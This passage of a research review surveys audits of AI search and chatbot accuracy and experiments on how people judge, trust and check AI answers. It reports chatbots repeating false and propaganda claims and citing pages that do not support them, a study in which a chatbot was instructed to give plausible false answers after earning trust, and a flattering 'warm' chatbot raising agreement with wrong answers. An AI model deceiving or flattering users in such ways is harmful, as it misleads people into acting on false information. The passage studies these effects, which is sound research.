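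A correct answer with a poor link can mislead people who follow the usual advice to check sources. If they open the link and can't find the fact, they may reject the answer, which leaves them worse off than people who never clicked.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, compared each one with the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0% were unsupported. For 4.1% of the claims, the page conflicted with the claim, and for 7.0%, the text they could retrieve didn't mention it. This comparison doesn't establish whether a claim is true, because the cited page may be wrong or leave out correct information.

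Xu and colleagues' 11% and Oumi's 56% are closer than they look, because Xu and colleagues counted claims and Oumi counted whole answers. If an overview makes ten claims and each independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is $1 - 0.89^{10}$, or about 69%. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in the weaker overviews, which would lower the share of overviews that contain at least one.

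The best evidence on medical questions comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, and 96.4% produced an AI Overview. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question. It adds points for what a good answer should include, such as a statement that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and subtracts points for harmful content, such as advice to double a dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. An answer's score is its points divided by the maximum possible.

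The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on the criteria for accuracy and only 21.6% on those for completeness. An entirely correct answer can lose most of its points by leaving things out, so the overall score doesn't show what share of the overviews were wrong. The overviews averaged 283 words, and some marking schemes give points for asking the user for missing details, which a chatbot can do more easily than a summary box. The questions were also unusually long for a search engine, with a median of 31 words.

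For some of the health questions, the doctors had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid. Of the overviews for those questions, 22.2% contained such a claim. An AI model graded the overviews, but it agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. They used HallOumi, a program that checks text against sources, and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi had rejected a statement that they thought the page supported, so they raised their estimate. HallOumi was made by Oumi, and if Oumi used it for the Times without a similar correction, its 56% figure is probably too high.

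Overviews also had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by the doctors' standards. Xu and colleagues found that overviews citing more credible sites were hardly more faithful to those sites. A respected site among the links is therefore weak evidence that the overview summarizes its page correctly, and even an overview that does so may give wrong medical advice.

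Researchers disagree about the quality of the pages that AI search cites. Aral and colleagues found that it cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams rated sites differently, with Aral's using broad classes and Xu's using numerical scores, and Xu's team also tested newer AI overviews with different searches. Either difference could explain the conflict. For health, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews favored commercial publishers such as WebMD over universities and governments, and that the pages they cited did worse than Google's top five results on four of six quality criteria. These criteria, such as whether a page names its authors and gives a date, are only rough signs that its contents are correct.

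Nearly 30% of the sites cited in the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied didn't appear on the first page of results, so an AI Overview doesn't just summarize the links below it.

### False claims and propaganda

Some auditors test chatbots by asking about claims they already know to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false stories, has done this for several years. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

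The chatbots declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, by which time they were searching the web. The share of false answers nearly doubled over that year, but if all the remaining answers corrected the false claim, the share of corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search, which few audits do. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States and to four search engines.

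NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. All six met this standard on a question about a monastery. Meta AI failed on a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, which it wrongly attributed to a French magazine. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

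When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. This standard was lenient on search engines, because a page with one accurate link passed even though a user might have clicked on a false one.

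AI summaries on search pages did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on only about a dozen answers.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves users uninformed but doesn't give them a false story to repeat.

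### Comparing trust with test scores

In September 2025, the British consumer organization Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in the United Kingdom about their trust in AI tools and tested six tools with 40 questions about money, law, health, and travel and consumer rights. Specialists, including staff from its legal and money helplines, graded the answers.

About half of the adults surveyed used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. Perplexity scored highest, at 71 out of 100, followed by AI Overviews (70), Gemini (69), Copilot (68), ChatGPT (64) and Meta AI (55). Which? described a "worrying mismatch" between users' trust and the quality of the answers.

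The 47% is a share of people, whereas the scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and whether an answer advised seeing a professional, so the two can't be compared directly. A tool with a score of 70 may be right more or less often than 70% of the time. Someone with "reasonable" trust in it hasn't obviously misjudged it, and some of the 53% who trusted AI less may have been too wary.

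Other findings are better evidence that people misjudge these tools. A third of the adults believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, but one AI Overview about when to book flights relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. ChatGPT was the most popular tool and had the second-lowest score, though a difference of a few points on 40 questions could be due to chance. No audit has found a tool that deserves complete trust, but in a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

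An overall score also doesn't show which questions a tool gets wrong. Which? asked the tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Meta AI, which scored lowest overall, corrected the mistake and suggested what to do with the extra £5,000.

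For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested AI models' answers about public services on a larger scale. Its researchers used 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, to produce more than 22,000 questions with official answers. The models were generally accurate but made occasional serious errors. One wrong answer was that adding a father's name to a birth certificate always requires a court order, which could have sent a parent to court unnecessarily. Some of the worst examples came from small, free models that few people use directly, so these examples are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

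When the researchers told models to be more concise, accuracy fell. But longer answers were harder to read because they buried the relevant facts among unrelated ones.

Several British tests found that chatbots tend to give one answer for the whole UK, even though rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Which? saw this often on legal questions, and one model in the Open Data Institute's test suggested a grant to a pregnant woman in Scotland that isn't available there. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, found the same mistake. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics, but some gave outdated figures as current. Users who know that the rules differ can guard against the regional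 mistake by saying where they live.

### Why success on hard problems is a poor guide

People usually judge competence by the hardest thing they have seen someone do. Someone who can solve equations, for example, can almost certainly add. This inference is less reliable for language models. ChatGPT settled open mathematical conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues, but in the EBU's tests an earlier version said a pope who had died was still in office.

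The same audit included other easy questions. Not counting sourcing problems, 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from had a significant problem, as did 18% of answers about whether Türkiye is in the EU. Missing context counted as a problem, so some of these answers may have contained no false statement. The audit also tested free versions from mid-2025, so the figures don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail on such questions.

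A model can be good at mathematics and still miss news that is easy for a person to follow, such as the election of a new pope in May 2025. A model that doesn't search has only its training text to draw on, and one that does search may rely on an old page. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

People who have seen a chatbot solve a hard problem still have reason to check its answers about who holds an office or what this year's tax allowance is.

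People can also trust chatbots too little. Someone who sees a chatbot name the wrong pope may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything and reject its correct solution to an equation.

### From test questions to everyday use

Audit results are hard to convert into a number of wrong answers in daily life. Search Engine Land applied the 9% error rate for AI Overviews to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. The figure would be about 7 million an hour if 13.7% of searches do, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, or about 34 million if 67% do, as Aral and colleagues found for the United States. Both figures also assume that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions, but people often search only to find a website.

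Google objected that the questions in the propaganda test were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure average accuracy, and it applies to most audits. But people who ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery have probably already seen the false claim that it did, and a tool's average accuracy on everyday questions is of little use to them.

Auditors also tend to ask each question once. Full Fact repeated its questions daily and found that the same chatbot could contradict itself over time, which a single round would have missed. Companies sometimes fix their tools' responses to the specific questions that failed in an audit. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had also changed. An auditor who reused those questions a year later would probably see more improvement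 than users get on other questions.

The EBU's 45% figure is already dated, because it comes from mid-2025, when ChatGPT was using GPT-4o and Gemini was using 2.5 Flash. Which? ran its survey and its tests in the same month, so it did not compare an old audit with a new survey.

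## Experiments on how people judge an answer

Researchers test whether people can judge a particular answer by showing them answers whose accuracy is already known and asking whether each one is accurate.

### Rating answers one at a time

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, and were told not to look anything up.

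The researchers also measured how confident the models were, without asking them to state a percentage. For the exam questions, they took the probability the model gave to each answer letter, A to D, and rescaled the four to add up to one. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots don't normally display these numbers, so participants had only the text to judge by.

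Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Ana, who accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, would get a perfect score of 1. Ben, who accepted 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, would score 0.52 if ties count as half.

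| Answers from | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide to whether an answer was right, but little of that information reached people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

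On the exam questions, people's calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. On the trivia questions, they were almost as well calibrated as the model but just as poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overconfidence for two of the three models. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than usual. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set of exam questions right, but only 55% of the 350 in the experiment. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who gave every trivia answer a 75% chance of being right would be 12 points overconfident on the smaller set and 10 points underconfident on the larger one. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, which got 50% of the chosen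 exam questions right and 51% of the full set.

All three models are also old, and current ones are right far more often, so the size of the overconfidence is weak evidence about people who use chatbots in late 2026. People may still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because a newer model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiment.

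### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version was a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference. The researchers had given the model its chosen answer and asked it to explain why it was or wasn't sure, so even a wrong answer could come with a long argument in its favor. Most participants didn't know enough about the subject to see where the argument failed.

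"I am not sure" did lower participants' confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing ratings instead of running a new trial, keeping only those where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match was "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" above that and up to 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75.

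Among the ratings the researchers kept, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.150, compared with 0.264 with the model's usual explanations, and their AUC was 0.694, compared with 0.589. Both measures also improved for the other two models. The researchers had picked the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings, so these figures overstate the improvement. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.203 and 0.649, still better than with the usual explanations.

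Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice version, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who doubted the model's answer had only their own knowledge to find a better one, whereas someone at home could search for it.

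### AI labels and links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) kept the text of the answer the same and varied what surrounded it, whereas Steyvers and colleagues had varied the text itself. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers that Google's AI had written, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines.

One group learned that AI had written the answers. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it. Four more groups saw the AI version, each with a different added feature: links to sources, colored highlighting, the share of users who had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

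On a seven-point scale, participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend. The table gives the difference in points from the plain AI version.

| Version of the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
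|---|---|---|
| Labeled as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI, with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI, with highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI, with helpfulness figures | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI, with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small on a seven-point scale. The AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points, and this result failed one of Li and Aral's own checks. When they repeatedly reshuffled participants' group assignments at random in the data, a difference at least as large appeared about 27% of the time. For willingness to share, this happened only about 2% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an AI label makes people believe text less, and better evidence that it makes them less willing to share it.

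Graduates, people who had worked in technology and frequent users of AI rated the AI answers higher than others did. Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did, although Pew Research Center found almost no gap between the parties in its poll on AI summaries.

Inflation was the only one of the nine subjects on which the AI label clearly lowered trust. The answer on inflation contained a serious mistake. It listed higher government spending and lower taxes among the ways to fight inflation, although these are remedies for falling prices. The label may have made some people read more critically. But a result on one subject in nine could be due to chance, and the label had no clear effect on trust in the other faulty answer, which was about vaccines.

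Links raised trust even when one of them was bad. Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a dead or irrelevant one, and trust fell by a negligible 0.02 points. The other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment tested whether people notice one bad link among good ones. This is realistic, because Rao and colleagues found that invented links were a minority in every system they examined. Participants spent the most time on their first question, but even those who saw a bad link there didn't trust the answer noticeably less.

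In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Notre Dame tested how links, including irrelevant ones, affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. They had 303 people put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants got relevant links from a Google search, and others got links that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

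Average trust was 7.73 with no links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. A single link thus did about as much as five.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random links raise trust, but their figures only weakly support this. Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points over no links, while random links raised it by about 0.13, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The evidence is stronger that people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, a difference of 0.27 points.

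Li and Aral found no such difference, probably because their bad links were harder to notice. In the Notre Dame experiment, every link in the random condition was wrong, and participants who hovered over one saw a web address that might have nothing to do with the question.

People who checked a link in this way also gave lower ratings. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, because the researchers didn't decide at random who would check, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Ding and colleagues expected checking to go with lower trust, because they were testing the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Participants who checked a random link didn't trust the next answers any less. Either they hadn't noticed that the link was irrelevant, or they didn't hold it against the chatbot.

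Neither experiment compared people's ratings with the accuracy of the answers, so neither can show whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* came closer with a test of AI labels, in which 433 people rated the credibility of social media posts about science. As The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports, an AI label sometimes made false posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible. Such a label could leave average trust unchanged while making people worse at telling true from false. Li and Aral's experiment couldn't have detected this, because they reported trust in each answer without separating true statements from false ones. However, people may judge an answer they asked for differently from a post that appears in their feed.

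### Highlighting, ratings and explanations

In Li and Aral's experiment, green highlighting on a statement meant that Google had found web content likely to agree with it. Orange meant that Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Participants saw some answers with both colors and others with orange only.

Answers highlighted only in orange scored 0.34 points lower on trust than answers highlighted in both colors, and 0.49 points lower on willingness to share. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, the orange-only version accounts for nearly all of the average 0.16-point drop in trust, and the two-color version barely changed it. Li and Aral nonetheless report that both versions lowered trust. They also conclude that highlighting makes people less trusting whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but they didn't test this directly because no group saw green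 alone.

A drop in trust may be reasonable here, because Li and Aral highlighted in orange the claims they had checked and found to be disputed online, and a careful reader should doubt those claims. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the orange sentences, which is the purpose of highlighting, or trusted the entire answer less.

The helpfulness figures are a clearer case of misplaced trust, because people adjusted their trust to random numbers that Li and Aral had made up. Participants read that a certain percentage of users had found the AI's information on the subject helpful, with the figure falling either between 65 and 95% or between 5 and 35%. The effects of the high and low figures canceled out in the average, but trust was 0.21 points lower with the low figures than with the high ones.

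The explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average. It described both strengths and weaknesses, including Google's account of how it reduces hallucinations. Among people who had never used generative AI, it raised trust. Some of them may have been too skeptical before, so the increase wasn't necessarily a mistake, but readers can't use a general description of the technology to judge whether the answer below it is true.

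### A conversational tone

Chatbots also differ from search engines in tone. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false answers more believable. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Pennsylvania State University, where Sundar works.

The researchers told 477 people that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated how credible the information was.

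People found the conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by a rule of thumb they call the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A chatty assistant makes people less likely to apply it. But whether an assistant can detect emotions has little to do with whether it is right about cancer treatment, and its chatty tone was no evidence that its claims about ginger were true.

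Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. For some of them clicking it was optional, and the rest had to click it before going on. A final group had neither the icon nor the button.

The icon alone didn't make people more skeptical. Those who clicked a button found the false information less credible, and nearly half of the participants who had a choice clicked. As in the Notre Dame experiment, people who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who saw it had to click.

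Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so more skepticism was always an improvement. Chatbots in ordinary use give mostly true answers, so a good verification tool would have to raise confidence in true answers as well as lower it in false ones. The experiment could only show whether a tool lowered confidence in false answers.

### From one answer to the next

People also form expectations of a chatbot from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 sets, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

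For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a chatbot's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. To study the rest, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimate. The predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so errors counted for more than successes. A mistake on an easy question could matter a great deal. People were unlikely to change their view of whether a chatbot could handle a complex chemistry question after it got a basic question about color right, but they were more likely to if it got the color question wrong.

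As the audits showed, a language model's success on one question can be a poor guide to how it will do on another. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions the players in a soccer match held after trading places, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two simple scenarios described something clearly morally wrong. In both cases, people who saw a correct answer to the first question became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

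Such inferences can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user finds this out and asks for nothing else, so every answer is right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it succeed at the hard problems, assumes it can do all three kinds, and asks for equal amounts of each, so a third of the answers are wrong.

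Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using their prediction program to estimate what people would expect from each. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but came last when overrating a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as underrating a right one. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

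The differences behind that last ranking are tiny. The scores ran from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is roughly one minus the confidence people would have had in answers that turned out to be wrong. That confidence would have been about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. More importantly, people would have given wrong answers from weak and strong models alike a better than even chance of being right.

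Other research suggests that people judge AI by their experience of human abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for a human is hard for a language model. In the paper's own experiment, participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes a related tendency to decide that a model either can or can't do something, when it may succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

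Vafa and colleagues' participants saw a single answer before revising their estimate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether to accept the system's output. The researchers scripted the outputs to fix the system's accuracy for each task.

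People carried their opinion of the system from one task to the next. If they ended one task believing it was 10 points more accurate, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task is often good at others, and a new user has little else to go on. But people who carry over too much may trust a system to plan a trip because it corrects grammar well, or reject its correct grammar advice because it planned a trip badly.

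People were also slow to change their minds within a task. Biswas and colleagues' participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70%, held as firmly as if they had already seen the system get seven out of ten answers right, and the system then gets four of the next ten right. Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 55%, equivalent to 11 correct answers out of 20. Someone who moved half as far would lower it only to 62 or 63%.

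Earlier research on "algorithm aversion" found that a few visible errors can destroy trust in an automated system. Biswas and colleagues' participants, by contrast, reacted too little to the evidence. This matters because their beliefs about the system's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. People who knew more about AI also started with higher estimates of the system's accuracy.

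### Wary of AI but convinced by the answer

In polls, most Americans are wary of chatbots, and Li and Aral's participants were a little less willing to pass on text with an AI label. Steyvers and colleagues' participants, however, overestimated the models' accuracy. These findings can both be true because the researchers made different comparisons. Li and Aral compared trust in AI text with trust in the same text under another label, while Steyvers and colleagues compared trust in AI answers with the accuracy of those answers.

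Suppose someone gives a statement an 80% chance of being true if it comes from an ordinary search result and 76% if it comes from a chatbot. If the chatbot is right 55% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on the questions in the experiment, this person overrates its answers by 21 percentage points, despite trusting it less than the search result.

People also have different things in mind when they answer the two kinds of question. A poll question about AI in general may remind them of invented sources and embarrassing mistakes reported in the news. When they read a particular answer, they see its explanation, links and tone, each of which can raise their confidence without making the answer more likely to be true.

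Readers who distrust chatbots in general could mark down every answer equally. Taking 20 points off each rating may improve a reader's calibration, but it leaves their AUC the same, because the answers stay in the same order. Whether calibration improves depends on how accurate the chatbot is. A reader whose ratings average 85% would go from 30 points too high to 10 points too high with GPT-3.5's answers in the experiment. With Google's AI Overviews, which got 91% of short factual questions right in February 2026, the same reader would go from 6 points too low to 26 points too low, and would reject more correct answers.

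## Experiments and browsing records on whether people check

People who can't tell whether an answer is right by reading it can still check it against another source. Surveys record only how often people say they check, so some researchers have logged what participants did before settling on an answer, and others have collected browsing records from people's own computers.

### Checking a chatbot against a video

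In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about short online videos, such as what the thieves dropped when they robbed the Louvre in 2025. Each person answered nine questions over three rounds and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. One group had only the videos. A second also had a chatbot that had processed the videos and answered accurately. A third had a chatbot that answered accurately for two rounds, then followed the researchers' instructions to give plausible false answers in the last one. Checking was quick, because every answer was in a video under five minutes long.

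The researchers also logged whether people watched the part of the video containing the answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for the longer videos, partly calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate chatbot | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive chatbot | 81% | 17% |

People who had an accurate chatbot and skipped the video did about as well as people who watched it without a chatbot. By the last round, the group with the accurate chatbot was working 37% faster on longer videos than the group with no chatbot.

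Among people who skipped the video, those with the deceptive chatbot scored 32.5 points lower than those with no chatbot. For videos under a minute, the difference was 29.1 points. Watching the relevant part protected people well, but with the longer videos, about 60% of the answers in the deceptive round came from people who hadn't watched it.

Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. People who had skipped the video were slightly less confident than those who had watched it, but their confidence was almost the same whether they had an accurate chatbot, a deceptive one or none.

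A minority became suspicious. With shorter videos, people asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of answers when the chatbot was accurate and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. People had a limited ability to tell false answers from true ones.

People chose whether to watch, so the comparisons among those who skipped are less reliable than in a typical randomized experiment. In the group without a chatbot, only about a quarter of the answers came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part. These people may have been unusually careless, which would make an accurate chatbot look more helpful than it was and a deceptive one less harmful. Participants had also just seen two rounds of accurate answers, which gave them good reason to trust the third round. Few chatbots in ordinary use go from reliable to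 almost always wrong without warning.

### Habitual checkers and people who never check

Checking is harder on the open web, where pages disagree. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. For each person, the chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and India in the late 19th century, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

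Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 checked some answers but not others. People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

People whose trust in chatbots in general was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. More trusting people were thus more prone to overreliance, and less trusting people to underreliance. The two effects roughly canceled out across all six questions, but the chatbot was wrong on half of them. If it had been right nine times out of ten, the more trusting people would probably have done better overall.

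The pattern was stronger for people's beliefs about particular questions. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did much better when its answer was wrong and much worse when it was right. One participant wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it." Another dismissed chatbots as "mostly wrong", although the one they used had been right half the time.

Some of this may be cause and effect in reverse. After participants answered each question, Yazan and colleagues asked them how hard it was for the chatbot, and they asked about trust at the end. Finding a page that contradicted the chatbot might well have led someone to rate the question as harder and chatbots as less trustworthy.

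Trusting people also opened fewer outside pages but were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The second answer comes from the same source as the first, so asking again doesn't verify the first answer.

Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. The researchers emphasize that warmth about doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 1.9 times the odds, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

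Opening more web pages wasn't associated with more accurate answers. But the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so web search was an unusually poor check here. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they had consulted more AI tools than usual. The people who use several tools therefore probably differ in some other way. Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI tool to verify answers, but their own analysis gives this little support.

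Everyone in the experiment knew the extension was recording them, and most people invited dropped out when they learned they had to install it. Ordinary users may check less than those who stayed.

### What people click on at home

Pew Research Center collected a month of browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. Lieb reports that these adults clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without.

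These figures don't show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google doesn't show them at random. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound wants a number and might leave without clicking even without a summary.

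Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to allow for this by adjusting for the length and grammar of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained, but they don't claim a causal effect, since searches with and without a summary may differ in ways they couldn't measure. They also probably misclassified some searches, because they had to rerun them in April to find out which ones produced a summary.

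An experiment can settle this by controlling who sees the summaries. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited American Chrome users in January 2026 and had them install an extension for two weeks. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

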